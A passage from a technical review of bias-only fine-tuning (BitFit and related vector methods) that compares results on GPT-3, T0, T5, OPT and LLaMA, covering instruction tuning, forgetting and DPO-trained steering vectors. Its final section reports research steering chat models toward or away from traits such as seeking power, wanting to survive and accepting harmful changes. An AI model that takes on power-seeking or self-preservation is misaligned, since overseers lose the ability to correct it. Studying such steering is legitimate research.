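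BitFit scored 2.5 points lower than full fine-tuning on WikiSQL and 0.7 ROUGE-1 points lower on SAMSum, but 1.5 points higher on MNLI. Training was too expensive to repeat every run, so Hu and colleagues report only the typical variation between seeds, which is 0.5 points on WikiSQL, 0.1 on MNLI and 0.1 to 0.2 on SAMSum. All three differences are well above that variation, so the claim that BitFit underperforms full fine-tuning holds on WikiSQL and SAMSum but is wrong on MNLI.

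The comparison with LoRA is clearer, since BitFit scored lower than LoRA on all three tasks, even though the smaller LoRA trained only a third as many parameters. Hu and colleagues also tested two methods that train vectors in place of extra tokens, and BitFit matched or beat both on every measure. It beat the smaller of two adapters by 1.2 points on MNLI but lost to it on the other tasks.

BitFit's lead over full fine-tuning on MNLI may be due more to a weak baseline than to BitFit itself. The two LoRA versions and the larger adapter also beat full fine-tuning by at least two points on this task, so full fine-tuning probably fell short of what GPT-3 can do. If full fine-tuning had matched LoRA, BitFit would have trailed it by about 0.7 points.

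An unfair learning rate is unlikely to explain the results, because Hu and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each method. They arrived at 1.6e-3 for BitFit and 5e-6 for full fine-tuning, a 320-fold difference, so at least one of the methods would have done badly with a shared rate.

BitFit did worst on large datasets with BERT-type models, but best on the largest dataset, MNLI, with GPT-3. The type of task may explain the difference. MNLI requires a choice among three labels, while WikiSQL and SAMSum require the model to write something that depends on many details of the input. Adding constants may be enough to improve a judgement the model can already make, but not to teach it a new mapping from questions to queries.

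Another explanation is the length of training. Every run lasted two epochs with batches of 128 examples, or about 6,140 steps on MNLI, 880 on WikiSQL and 230 on SAMSum. AdamW moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step, and the rate fell linearly to zero. At a learning rate of 1.6e-3, a bias entry could therefore move by about 4.9 on MNLI, 0.7 on WikiSQL and 0.2 on SAMSum. BitFit did best on MNLI, where its biases could move the most. On BERT it had needed up to twenty epochs for some tasks, so longer training on the two smaller datasets might have narrowed the gap.

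Hu and colleagues' experiments with LoRA also show that the position of the trained parameters matters more than their number. When they applied LoRA only to the query maps, accuracy on WikiSQL never exceeded 70.5 at any rank they tested. At rank 64, it scored 70.0 with about 151 million trained parameters, while BitFit scored 71.3 with less than a tenth as many. Applying LoRA to the value maps as well raised its score to 73.4, even at rank 1. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that value biases are more useful than query biases, although LoRA changes weights and Huang and colleagues changed only biases.

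### T0: behind everywhere, with a low learning rate

The second paper seems to support the claim most strongly. In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022), Liu, Tam and colleagues tuned T0-3B, a three-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 with additional training on many tasks written as prompts. They used only 20 to 70 examples for each new task. They drew five random sets of examples, tested the model with several wordings of the prompt and took the median accuracy.

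The BitFit runs also trained the gains of the normalization layers, so they were not strictly bias-only. Another set of runs trained the gains alone. The table lists eight of the eleven test sets. The task in StoryCloze is to choose the right ending to a short story. ANLI is similar to MNLI but harder, and has three rounds of questions.

| Test set | Gains only | BitFit with gains | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
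|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 76.0 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 81.0 |
| StoryCloze | 88.7 | 88.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| WSC | 63.5 | 61.5 | 60.6 | 65.4 |
| WiC | 52.2 | 51.7 | 55.2 | 57.7 |
| RTE | 71.8 | 72.2 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| CB | 57.1 | 57.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| ANLI, round 1 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| ANLI, round 3 | 36.3 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 40.2 |

BitFit scored lower than full fine-tuning on all eight tasks, by an average of 9.1 points. The largest gap, 30.4 points on CB, is 17 of the 56 questions in its validation set. LoRA beat BitFit on every task except WSC, where scores varied too much between runs for the 0.9-point difference to be meaningful. BitFit had performed well on BERT-type models with very little data, so these results look like a real effect of model size.

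The first two columns suggest another cause. Adding the biases to the gains changed no score by more than 2.0 points, and three of the eight changed by at most 0.1. The method trained 1.3 million parameters, of which about 250,000 were gains, so the roughly one million biases added little to the scores.

The biases may hardly have moved. Liu and colleagues trained BitFit for 300 steps at a learning rate of 3e-4, the same settings as for full fine-tuning, and LoRA for 1,000 steps at 3e-3, with linear decay in both cases. If each step is about as large as the learning rate, a bias entry could move by at most about 0.045 in total, compared with 1.5 for an entry in LoRA's matrices. For GPT-3, the best learning rate for biases was hundreds of times the rate for full fine-tuning, and it was also much higher in the BERT experiments.

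The biases in T0 were probably new as well. Lialin and colleagues note that T5 has bias terms only in its relative attention weights, which are too few to account for a million parameters. A new bias normally trains as well as an existing one, but these runs used Adafactor, an optimizer that can scale each step to the parameter's current size. With that option on, biases that start at zero would move even more slowly.

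The loss function put BitFit at a further disadvantage. Liu and colleagues added two terms to the ordinary loss. The first, length normalization, stops the model from favouring short answers, and the second, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of wrong answers. They adopted both because they improved full fine-tuning, from 60.7 to 63.3 on average. For BitFit, the unlikelihood term did harm. With length normalization alone, its score was higher on every one of these test sets for which the comparison is available:

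| Test set | BitFit, both terms | BitFit, length normalization only | Full fine-tuning, length normalization only |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.0 | 80.0 | 86.0 |
| StoryCloze | 88.6 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| WSC | 61.5 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| WiC | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| RTE | 72.2 | 75.5 | 75.8 |
| CB | 57.1 | 67.9 | 89.3 |

With this loss, BitFit matched full fine-tuning on RTE and WiC and was about a point behind on StoryCloze. It remained far behind on CB and on HellaSwag, which also tests choosing the right ending. On HellaSwag it scored 31.3, compared with 47.1 for full fine-tuning. The loss therefore does not explain the whole gap, but the low learning rate could explain the rest.

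BitFit did not fall short because it trained too few parameters. Liu and colleagues' method, (IA)³, trains vectors that multiply the keys, the values and the hidden units of the MLP. It trained 540,000 parameters, fewer than half as many as BitFit, and averaged 64.6, above full fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues' method reached 83.9 on CB with only 20,000 trained parameters, although it did worse than BitFit on RTE. Both methods used higher learning rates and longer training than BitFit, so their success does not show that additive vectors are inferior.

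The third paper that Lialin and colleagues cite, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), introduced T0. Its main finding is that training on many prompted tasks helps a model handle new ones without further training. This finding doesn't address which parameters to fine-tune, so the case against BitFit depends on the GPT-3 and T0 results.

### A related method on T5

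Lialin and colleagues left BitFit out of their experiments because T5 lacks ordinary biases. They did train T5's normalization gains alone, which, like biases, are vectors and very few. They used three model sizes and four tasks: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), RTE, COPA and summarizing news articles. For the first three tasks, they tried three learning rates per method.

| Model | Gains only | LoRA (query and value maps) | Full fine-tuning |
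|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (0.7B) | 64.7 | 67.4 | 67.2 |
| T5-3B | 73.0 | 75.5 | 74.8 |
| T5-11B | 73.8 | 76.2 | 73.3 |

As the models grew, the gains went from 2.5 points behind full fine-tuning to 1.9 behind and then 0.5 ahead, although their number stayed at about 120,000. Full fine-tuning did worse on the 11B model than on the 3B model, which suggests a training problem, so this trend is weak evidence that larger models need fewer changed parameters. The gains were 2.7, 2.5 and 2.4 points behind LoRA, a gap that barely narrowed with size.

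These experiments also show how much a method's ranking depends on the set-up. (IA)³ had beaten full fine-tuning on T0-3B, but here it scored 41.8 on T5-3B, 33 points below full fine-tuning. The highest learning rate Lialin and colleagues tried was 1e-3, a third of the rate Liu and colleagues had used, and their T5 lacked T0's additional training. A poor BitFit score from a single set-up should be treated with the same caution.

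### OPT and LLaMA-2: close to LoRA with little data

The OPT experiments by Huang and colleagues can be used to compare two model sizes within one family. They trained only the value biases, b_v, usually on 1,000 examples, and compared this method with LoRA on eleven tasks. The tasks include MultiRC and ReCoRD, which test reading comprehension, and DROP, whose questions about a passage often require arithmetic.

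| Task | OPT-1.3B, b_v | OPT-1.3B, LoRA | OPT-6.7B, b_v | OPT-6.7B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.1 | 93.6 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| RTE | 71.5 | 73.2 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| CB | 80.3 | 69.6 | 96.4 | 75.0 |
| BoolQ | 65.8 | 74.3 | 78.8 | 79.1 |
| WSC | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 | 63.5 |
| WiC | 61.6 | 50.0 | 65.2 | 50.4 |
| MultiRC | 69.0 | 73.2 | 73.9 | 74.4 |
| COPA | 77.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 |
| ReCoRD | 71.5 | 71.0 | 77.7 | 76.3 |
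| SQuAD | 79.8 | 79.7 | 86.9 | 85.7 |
| DROP | 28.2 | 27.9 | 32.4 | 31.1 |

Huang and colleagues' tables give parameter shares in per mille (‰), which is easy to misread as per cent. OPT-1.3B has 24 × 2,048 = 49,152 value biases, or 0.0038% of the model (0.04 per mille). OPT-6.7B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072, or 0.002% (0.02 per mille). LoRA trained about thirty times as many parameters in each model.

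Averaged over all eleven tasks, b_v beat LoRA by 0.8 points on the smaller model and 3.7 on the larger one. Most of that lead comes from CB and WiC. LoRA's training evidently failed on WiC, where it scored about 50, no better than guessing. On OPT-1.3B, that was worse than the untuned model's 57.3. CB is too small for its scores to be reliable, and b_v's 96.4 on OPT-6.7B came from an unusually lucky run.

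Without those two tasks, b_v scored 1.4 points below LoRA on OPT-1.3B and 0.5 points above it on OPT-6.7B. The change was largest on BoolQ and MultiRC, where LoRA's lead shrank from 8.5 points to 0.3 and from 4.2 to 0.5, respectively. This is some of the better evidence that the gap narrows with size, because the model family, the tasks and the research group stay the same. But it compares only two sizes, mostly with one run per score, and the failure on WiC suggests that LoRA's settings were not ideal.

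LLaMA-2-7B is about as large as OPT-6.7B and gets the same number of value biases, all newly added. Over three seeds, b_v scored 94.9 on SST-2, 85.0 on COPA and 89.4 on SQuAD, while LoRA scored 95.6, 83.3 and 90.4. The differences from LoRA are −0.7, +1.7 and −1.0 points, compared with +0.1, +1.0 and +1.2 on OPT-6.7B. These differences are small in both models, so having to add the biases before training them does not seem to lower scores much.

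These decoder comparisons show that value biases can match LoRA on a thousand examples. None of them includes full fine-tuning, so they don't show whether either method matches it.

### Reading a trend across different experiments

The effect of model size seems to differ between MNLI and RTE. On MNLI, which was tested on both the smallest and the largest models, BitFit's score minus that of full fine-tuning was −2.1 points on BERT-base, −1.6 on RoBERTa-base, −1.1 on BERT-large and +1.5 on GPT-3, so the gap seems to close and then reverse. The RTE results suggest the opposite, since the difference was +1.8 on BERT-base, +0.4 on RoBERTa-base, +1.3 on BERT-large and −7.6 on T0-3B.

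Learning rates probably account for much of the contradiction. The GPT-3 runs used learning rates tuned for each method, while the T0 runs trained biases at a rate suited to full fine-tuning. The amount of data also differed, from a few dozen examples for T0 to 393,000 for GPT-3 on MNLI. On BERT-type models, an increase of that size was enough for BitFit to go from outperforming full fine-tuning to trailing it.

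Comparing BitFit with LoRA instead avoids the weak full fine-tuning baseline on GPT-3. For RoBERTa-base, Hu and colleagues list MNLI scores of 84.7 for BitFit, taken from earlier work, and 87.5 for their own LoRA runs. This gap of 2.8 points shrinks to 0.7 on GPT-3. Scores near the ceiling naturally lie closer together, but the relative difference in errors also shrinks, with BitFit making 22% more errors than LoRA on RoBERTa-base and 8% more on GPT-3. This suggests that bias-only tuning becomes more competitive on MNLI as models grow, though the RoBERTa-base scores come from different papers and the two models differ in much more than size.

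The amount of data may also explain why value biases kept up with LoRA on OPT and LLaMA-2, while all the biases together fell behind it on GPT-3. The OPT and LLaMA-2 comparison used about 1,000 examples, and the GPT-3 comparison used at least 14,000. If the pattern from BERT-type models holds for decoders, value biases would also fall behind LoRA on OPT-6.7B once the training set was large enough.

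The effect of task type on the gap is harder to judge. On GPT-3, BitFit fell short of full fine-tuning only on the two tasks that require writing a database query or a summary. But on OPT, tuning the value biases did as well as LoRA on SQuAD and DROP, where the model also writes its answers. Those answers are usually a few words long, whereas a query or summary has many parts that must fit together. Bias-only tuning may therefore have more trouble with long outputs than with generation in general.

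BERT-base and BERT-large offer the best-controlled comparison with full fine-tuning, because the same researchers tested both with the same search over learning rates. On the larger model, BitFit trailed full fine-tuning by less on the three largest datasets and led by less on RTE, MRPC and CoLA, so the two methods' scores were closer. But BERT-large is only about three times as large as BERT-base, and extending that trend to GPT-3 would be a guess.

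The evidence shows that BitFit can work in models with more than a billion parameters. It moderately supports the idea that the gap to full fine-tuning narrows on classification tasks as models grow, but there is very little evidence that the gap disappears. The OPT models would suit a proper test because they have biases at every size. The test would compare bias-only tuning, LoRA and full fine-tuning at several model sizes, on both small and large training sets, with a separate learning-rate search for each method.

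### Scores by model size

In this table, a dash marks a missing score, and "All" means every bias was trainable. The LoRA scores for GPT-3 come from the smaller version.

| Model | Parameters | Task | Trained biases | Bias-only | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 109M | MNLI | all | 81.4 | – | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa-base | 125M | MNLI | all | 84.7 | 87.5 | 87.6 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | SST-2 | b_v | 93.1 | 93.6 | – |
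| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | BoolQ | b_v | 65.8 | 74.3 | – |
| OPT-1.3B | 1.3B | SQuAD | b_v | 79.8 | 79.7 | – |
| T0-3B | 3B | RTE | all, plus gains | 72.2 | 78.3 | 79.8 |
| T0-3B | 3B | StoryCloze | all, plus gains | 88.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | SST-2 | b_v | 95.2 | 95.1 | – |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | BoolQ | b_v | 78.8 | 79.1 | – |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.7B | SQuAD | b_v | 86.9 | 85.7 | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | SST-2 | b_v, added | 94.9 | 95.6 | – |
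| LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | COPA | b_v, added | 85.0 | 83.3 | – |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7B | SQuAD | b_v, added | 89.4 | 90.4 | – |
| GPT-3 | 175B | MNLI | all | 91.0 | 91.7 | 89.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | WikiSQL | all | 71.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |
| GPT-3 | 175B | SAMSum (ROUGE-L) | all | 43.5 | 45.9 | 44.5 |

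## Training biases to follow instructions

Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained a separate set of biases for each GLUE task. In instruction tuning, a single set has to work for every request, including kinds of task that never appeared in training. The model adds the same constants whether a user wants a translation or a poem, so any difference in its response has to come from how the frozen weights process the wording of the request.

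The answers are also much longer than a class label. The model predicts each token from the text before it, so a single mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. If every token had a 1% chance of being such a mistake, only 13% of 200-token answers would be free of them. If the chance were 0.5%, 37% would be. Two methods that perform almost equally on one-word answers can therefore differ a lot on long ones.

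BitFit's storage advantage also matters less here, because a general assistant needs only one set of biases. It matters more if a company keeps a separately tuned assistant for each customer.

### T5 on 707 training tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Pengfei He's *Parameter Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2024), which used a version of T5-3B further trained to continue text. The data came from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of more than 1,600 tasks with written definitions. Each example gave the model the task's definition followed by an input. The study trained the model on 100 examples from each of 707 tasks, validated it on another 50 tasks, and tested it on 119 unseen English tasks.

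Every method ran for four epochs at five learning rates. LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning also ran at several sizes. The table gives the best result for each method, including prompt tuning, which trains only a few vectors placed before the input.

| Method | Best setting | Trained share | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | rate 1e-5 | 100% | 47.8 |
| LoRA | rank 512, rate 1e-4 | 9.6% | 47.1 |
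| Adapters | size 512, rate 1e-4 | 6.6% | 46.7 |
| Prefix tuning | length 512, rate 1e-4 | 0.9% | 41.6 |
| BitFit | rate 5e-4 | 0.04% | 41.5 |
| Prompt tuning | length 8, rate 5e-5 | 0.001% | 16.3 |

BitFit scored 6.3 points below full fine-tuning but probably achieved about 80% of its improvement over the untuned model. This estimate assumes that the untuned model would score about 16.3. Prompt tuning with eight vectors scored exactly that at all five learning rates, so it probably learned nothing. Model size mattered more than the tuning method. LoRA's best score on T5-Large, which has less than a third as many parameters as T5-3B, was 38.2, below BitFit's score on T5-3B.

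ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily next to each other. This amounts to accuracy for one-word labels but can mislead for sentences. If the reference is "the meeting is on Monday", "the meeting is not on Monday" scores 91 out of 100, while "they meet on Monday" scores 44.

T5 has almost no biases, and He does not explain where the trained ones came from. A new bias vector may have been added to every linear layer in the attention and MLP blocks. That would make 1,179,648 parameters, or 0.041% of the model's 2.85 billion, which fits the reported 0.04%. One in eight of these parameters would be a key bias, which has no effect in T5 because the model does not use rotary encoding. The count also includes the biases of cross-attention, through which T5's decoder reads the encoder's output. *Unfreeze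 with Care* (2022), which earlier applied BitFit to semantic parsing, also trained cross-attention biases.

A second round of experiments used LLaMA-2-7B and TÜLU, a more varied mixture of instructions written by people and by GPT models. It left out BitFit because only LoRA and adapters had come close to full fine-tuning on T5, where LoRA trailed by just 0.7 ROUGE-L points and BitFit by nine times as much. On LLaMA-2, LoRA scored 29.1 on grade-school mathematics, compared with 37.0 for full fine-tuning, and 19.7 on a coding test, compared with 33.9. A small gap in ROUGE-L on short tasks can therefore accompany a large gap in harder abilities.

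### Biases trained together with scales in LLaMA

The best-known instruction-tuned decoders with trained biases also train other parameters. Gao, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA-Adapter V2*, changed every linear layer of LLaMA from Wx to

```
y = s · (Wx + b)
```

with b starting at zero and the scale s at one. They also trained the normalization layers and a set of prompt vectors in the last 31 of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. The linear layers of LLaMA-7B have about 1.36 million outputs in total. If each output has its own bias and scale, these come to 2.7 million parameters, which matches the 0.04% that the paper reports.

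The scale makes this a different method from BitFit. Multiplying an output by s has the same effect as multiplying a row of W by s, so the training changes weights as well as biases.

Gao and colleagues trained a chatbot based on LLaMA-65B on 80,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, and GPT-4 judged its answers better than ChatGPT's on 50 of 80 questions. It is impossible to tell how much the biases contributed, because they did not train a version without the biases or one with the biases alone. V2 gives longer and more detailed answers than the first LLaMA-Adapter, which had only the prompt vectors, but they credit the improvement to both the new parameters and high-quality instruction data. They also found that the 7B chatbot understood context poorly while the 65B one answered very well, so much of the quality came from the base model.

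Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Parameter Efficiency in Fine-tuning via Representation Editing*, used far fewer parameters. Their method, RED, multiplies the output of each MLP block entry by entry with a trained vector and then adds a second trained vector:

```
h2 = l_scaling ⊙ h1 + l_bias
```

In LLaMA-2-7B, the added and scaling vectors have 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 parameters in total, half of them biases. The added vector acts as an output bias on the MLP, and the scaling vector rescales the rows of the MLP's last weight matrix.

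LLaMA-2-7B was trained on UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four answers each, scored by GPT-4. Training used only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, so it was ordinary supervised training. GPT-4 also judged the trained model's answers on two tests. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, across 805 requests. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10.

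*ReFT* (2024) repeats the AlpacaEval comparison and adds LoReFT and its simpler variant DiReFT, which have the same number of parameters as RED. Both methods change the hidden states of a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, and each change depends on the hidden state itself.

| Method | Trained parameters | AlpacaEval (% wins) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 6,739M | 80.93 | 4.35 |
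| LoRA, rank 16 | 8.39M | 81.48 | 4.43 |
| RED | 0.26M | 81.69 | 4.40 |
| DiReFT | 0.26M | 84.85 | – |
| LoReFT | 0.26M | 85.60 | – |
| LoReFT, 1,000 examples | 0.26M | 81.91 | – |

Wu and colleagues stress that RED had the highest win rate of their three methods. But it led LoRA by only about two answers out of 805, and a win rate over that many requests has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the three methods effectively tied. That is still a striking result for RED, since LoRA trained 32 times as many parameters.

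But AlpacaEval may not be demanding enough to reveal a lack of capacity. With only 1,000 training examples, LoReFT matched what full fine-tuning, LoRA and RED achieved with about 64 times as many. If so little data is enough, much of the score probably reflects features such as length, tone and layout, which a base model can adopt quickly. None of the three models in the RED experiment was a good chatbot, since on MT-Bench they all averaged about 5.7 for the first answer and only 3 for the follow-up.

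One of the RED paper's examples shows that a well-formed answer can be inaccurate. A user asks whether hairy bittercress is toxic to cats. The RED model gives a long answer, which Wu and colleagues praise as comprehensive, while the other two models only ask for more details. The long answer wrongly puts bittercress in the buttercup genus and then calls those plants generally safe for cats. Bittercress belongs to the mustard family, and buttercups are poisonous to cats.

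RED's paper tests biases and scales separately, but only on RoBERTa and three GLUE tasks. The full method averaged 82.4, the biases alone 81.1 and the scales alone 70.0, so the biases evidently contributed most of the performance there. It is unknown whether this also holds for instruction tuning, because there is no such comparison for LLaMA-2.

### Biases alone in a decoder

The only run that trains nothing but biases on general instruction data in a decoder appears to be an informal one, in *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Its author froze Qwen3-4B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, and trained vectors that the model adds to its hidden states. (The layer-wise vectors of Sinii and colleagues are similar, but their training data was purely mathematical.)

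In the smaller version, each of the 36 layers had one vector of 2,560 numbers, for a total of 92,160. The larger version had three vectors per layer, one after attention, one after the MLP and one at the end of the layer. The last two positions are equivalent, just as a layer-wise vector is equivalent to an output bias on the MLP. The author noticed that the trained vectors at these two positions became nearly redundant.

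Training used 100 to 20,000 conversations from Tulu 3, a public instruction dataset, each cut to 256 tokens. It took 15 minutes to about three hours on a consumer graphics card. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the models on 25 short conversations for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending each answer properly. The best vectors came close to the official instruction-tuned version of the same model. Their main weakness was in ending answers. The model sometimes went on to write the user's next message, especially in long conversations or after several similar requests.

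More data did not help. Vectors trained on 20,000 conversations were worse at ending their answers than vectors trained on 1,250. The vectors may have too few parameters to absorb more data, but the post gives two other possible reasons. First, training also rewarded predicting the user's messages, which are harder to predict than the assistant's and may have used up much of the vectors' capacity. Second, the dataset was not in random order, so the larger samples contained a different kind of conversation, although shuffling did not clearly improve the results.

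The author concludes that base models already contain what they need to act as an assistant. The result fits that view, but it is weak evidence of how well bias-only instruction tuning works, because the test was small and home-made, two of the eleven runs produced gibberish, and there was no LoRA or full fine-tuning run on the same data. The official version had far more training, so it is not a controlled baseline. The author also cautions that the scores did not always match personal experience with the models.

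*PEFT-Bench* (2025) compares seven methods, including BitFit, on the decoder LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. That model could already follow instructions, so the benchmark tests only adaptation to further tasks.

### Why BitFit fell short on T5

He suggests in one sentence that tuning biases alone has "limited expressivity", meaning that no choice of biases would make T5 behave as it does after full fine-tuning. This is a reasonable guess, since a bias adds the same values whatever its layer's input, but no experiment in the paper tests it. Other possible explanations are that BitFit trained too few parameters for so many tasks, or that training failed to find good values for them.

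The number of parameters explains at most part of the gap. Prefix tuning trained more than 20 times as many as BitFit and scored the same. LoRA is a better comparison. Its smallest version, rank 8, trained 4.7 million parameters, four times as many as BitFit, and scored 44.8. Raising the rank to 512 added 2.3 points, or about 0.4 per doubling. At that rate, LoRA would lose about 0.8 points if shrunk to BitFit's size and score 44.0, still 2.5 points ahead. This estimate is rough because LoRA's scores did not rise smoothly with rank. A run at rank 2 would measure the score directly, since LoRA on this model's query and key maps would then train 1,179,648 parameters, the same number as one bias for every linear layer.

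The case for poor optimization is stronger than the paper acknowledges:

| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 5e-5 | 1e-4 | 5e-4 | 1e-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 1.3 | 28.1 | 35.0 | 41.5 | 20.8 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 43.0 | 44.3 | 44.8 |

As the learning rate increases, BitFit's score rises steeply and then halves between 5e-4 and 1e-3, with no runs in between. A rate of 3e-4 or 7e-4 might well have beaten 41.5. LoRA at rank 8 was much less sensitive to the learning rate. The experiments also tried 30 LoRA settings across all ranks, but only five for BitFit. Some unstable runs produced no text, which lowered the averages, and this may have happened to BitFit at 1e-3.

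The score of 1.3 at the lowest rate is odd. Training took about 2,200 steps, so at a rate of 1e-5 with linear decay a bias entry could move by only about 0.01. If the biases started at zero, such small changes should have left the model almost unchanged. Yet it scored far below prompt tuning, which got 16.3 while apparently learning nothing. Perhaps the new biases started at random values, which would have disturbed the model, or perhaps a tiny change was enough to make T5 give empty answers. Either would be a problem with the set-up rather than a limit of bias-only training.

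The AlpacaEval scores give some support to the idea of limited expressivity. LoReFT, whose edits depend on the input, beat RED by 3.9 points with the same number of parameters. But *ReFT* copied RED's score from the earlier paper and tuned LoReFT's settings on a different instruction dataset, so the comparison also reflects tuning effort. On LLaMA-7B, LoReFT beat LoRA by 5.5 points on multiple-choice questions about everyday situations but trailed it by 4.3 on mathematics problems that require written-out reasoning. *ReFT* attributes the shortfall partly to the longer answers, because an edit to the prompt has less influence as the answer grows. A bias also acts on every new token, so its influence should not fade in this way.

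Testing BitFit on new examples of the 707 training tasks could separate these explanations. The T5 experiments ran this test without BitFit, and full fine-tuning scored 59.7, adapters 58.4 and LoRA 55.4. If BitFit scored poorly even after longer training and a finer search over learning rates, biases would probably lack the capacity for so many tasks. If it did well on these examples but poorly on the 119 unseen tasks, the problem would be generalization. Until someone runs this test, limited expressivity is a plausible explanation for part of the 6.3 points, and a poor learning rate could explain the rest.

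### Forgetting other abilities

Instruction tuning can damage abilities that the model had before. For biases, the closest thing to a measurement comes from Wu and colleagues, who gave their LLaMA-2-7B models a set of standard tests after training on UltraFeedback:

| Test | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RED |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional knowledge) | 46.6 | 44.4 | 42.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 16.2 | 15.0 | 11.9 |
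| ARC (science questions) | 73.3 | 72.1 | 72.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the right ending) | 80.0 | 78.6 | 77.9 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 74.0 | 75.9 | 72.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.1 | 44.8 | 47.6 |

RED had the lowest score on every test except TruthfulQA. That exception is doubtful because Wu and colleagues used TruthfulQA to choose which epoch's model to keep, and RED trained for ten epochs while the others trained for three. RED therefore had more chances to score well on it. Without TruthfulQA, RED averages 55.4, LoRA 57.2 and full fine-tuning 58.0.

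The paper has no scores for the untuned LLaMA-2, so RED may have damaged the model's knowledge and arithmetic, or the other two methods may have improved them. Running the same tests on the untuned model would show which happened and would take little extra work.

Training few parameters doesn't necessarily limit the damage. On RoBERTa, Ploner and Akbik found that BitFit disturbed the prediction of missing words more than full fine-tuning did. The evidence on LoRA is also mixed. The main finding of *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) is its title. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT-base learned several tasks in a row, and its forgetting of the earlier ones averaged 19.9% with full fine-tuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But final accuracy over all the tasks was also lower with LoRA, at 59.5% against 64.5% with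 full fine-tuning, so LoRA forgot less partly because it had learned less.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) found instead that Qwen2.5 models trained on clinical guidelines forgot more with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The largest difference was in following instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether answers meet explicit requirements, LoRA lost 11.1 and 14.1 points in two set-ups, while full fine-tuning lost 3.9 and 10.4.

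Biases carry a particular risk because they also act on text unrelated to the training data. In a small example from the LessWrong post, the model tended to answer in Spanish when the trained vectors were multiplied by three, although the training was meant to make it behave like an assistant. Restoring the original biases for other tasks does not solve this for a general assistant, which has to follow instructions and use the knowledge it had before fine-tuning in the same answer.

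## Training biases on preferences and rewards

Preference tuning and reinforcement learning, unlike instruction tuning, need only a judgement, such as which of two answers is better or whether a solution is correct. The main experiments with biases used Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. These have few or no biases, so the researchers added vectors to the residual stream, each equivalent to an output bias on an MLP.

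### The DPO loss with one trained vector

Direct preference optimization compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point. For a request with a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, the loss is

```
margin  =  [log p(A) − log p0(A)]  −  [log p(B) − log p0(B)]
loss    =  −log σ(β × margin)
```

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, p0 is the probability under the frozen copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The constant β controls how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. At the start p equals p0, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training raises log p(A) from −40 to −35 and lowers log p(B) from −38 to −41. The margin is then 5 + 3 = 8, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.37.

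In *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept this loss but trained only one vector v, which the model adds to the hidden state of every token after one chosen layer. The frozen copy is the same model with v set to zero, so training doesn't require a second model in memory. Unlike in BitFit, the backward pass can also stop at the chosen layer, because nothing below it is trained.

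Cao and colleagues also wanted −v to produce the opposite behaviour. At each training step they draw a direction d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, add d × v to the hidden states and use the loss

```
−log σ(d × β × margin)
```

When d is −1, the loss is low only if subtracting the vector makes the rejected answer more likely. Later layers are nonlinear, so reversing the vector may not reverse the margin. If the margin were a linear function of v, it always would, and training in the second direction would add nothing. For example, v might give a margin of 8 and −v a margin of 2, so both make the preferred answer more likely. Training in one direction would not correct this, but the two-way loss gives the reversed vector a loss of 0.80, above the starting value. The ablations vary the layer and the number of epochs but do not compare the two-way loss with the one-way loss, so how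 much the two-way loss helps is unknown.

### Steering one trait at a time

The experiments used Llama-2-7b-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two chat models whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. Cao and colleagues trained a separate vector for each trait, on 307 to 642 questions for the four "personas": seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and accepting changes that make the model less helpful, honest and harmless. Each question came with one answer that showed the trait and one that showed its opposite. GPT-4 then rated the steered model's answers to new questions from 1 (the opposite of the trait) to 4 (strongly showing it). These are the averages for Llama-2:

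| Trait | Vector subtracted | No vector | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| seeking power | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| seeking wealth | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| accepting harmful changes | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

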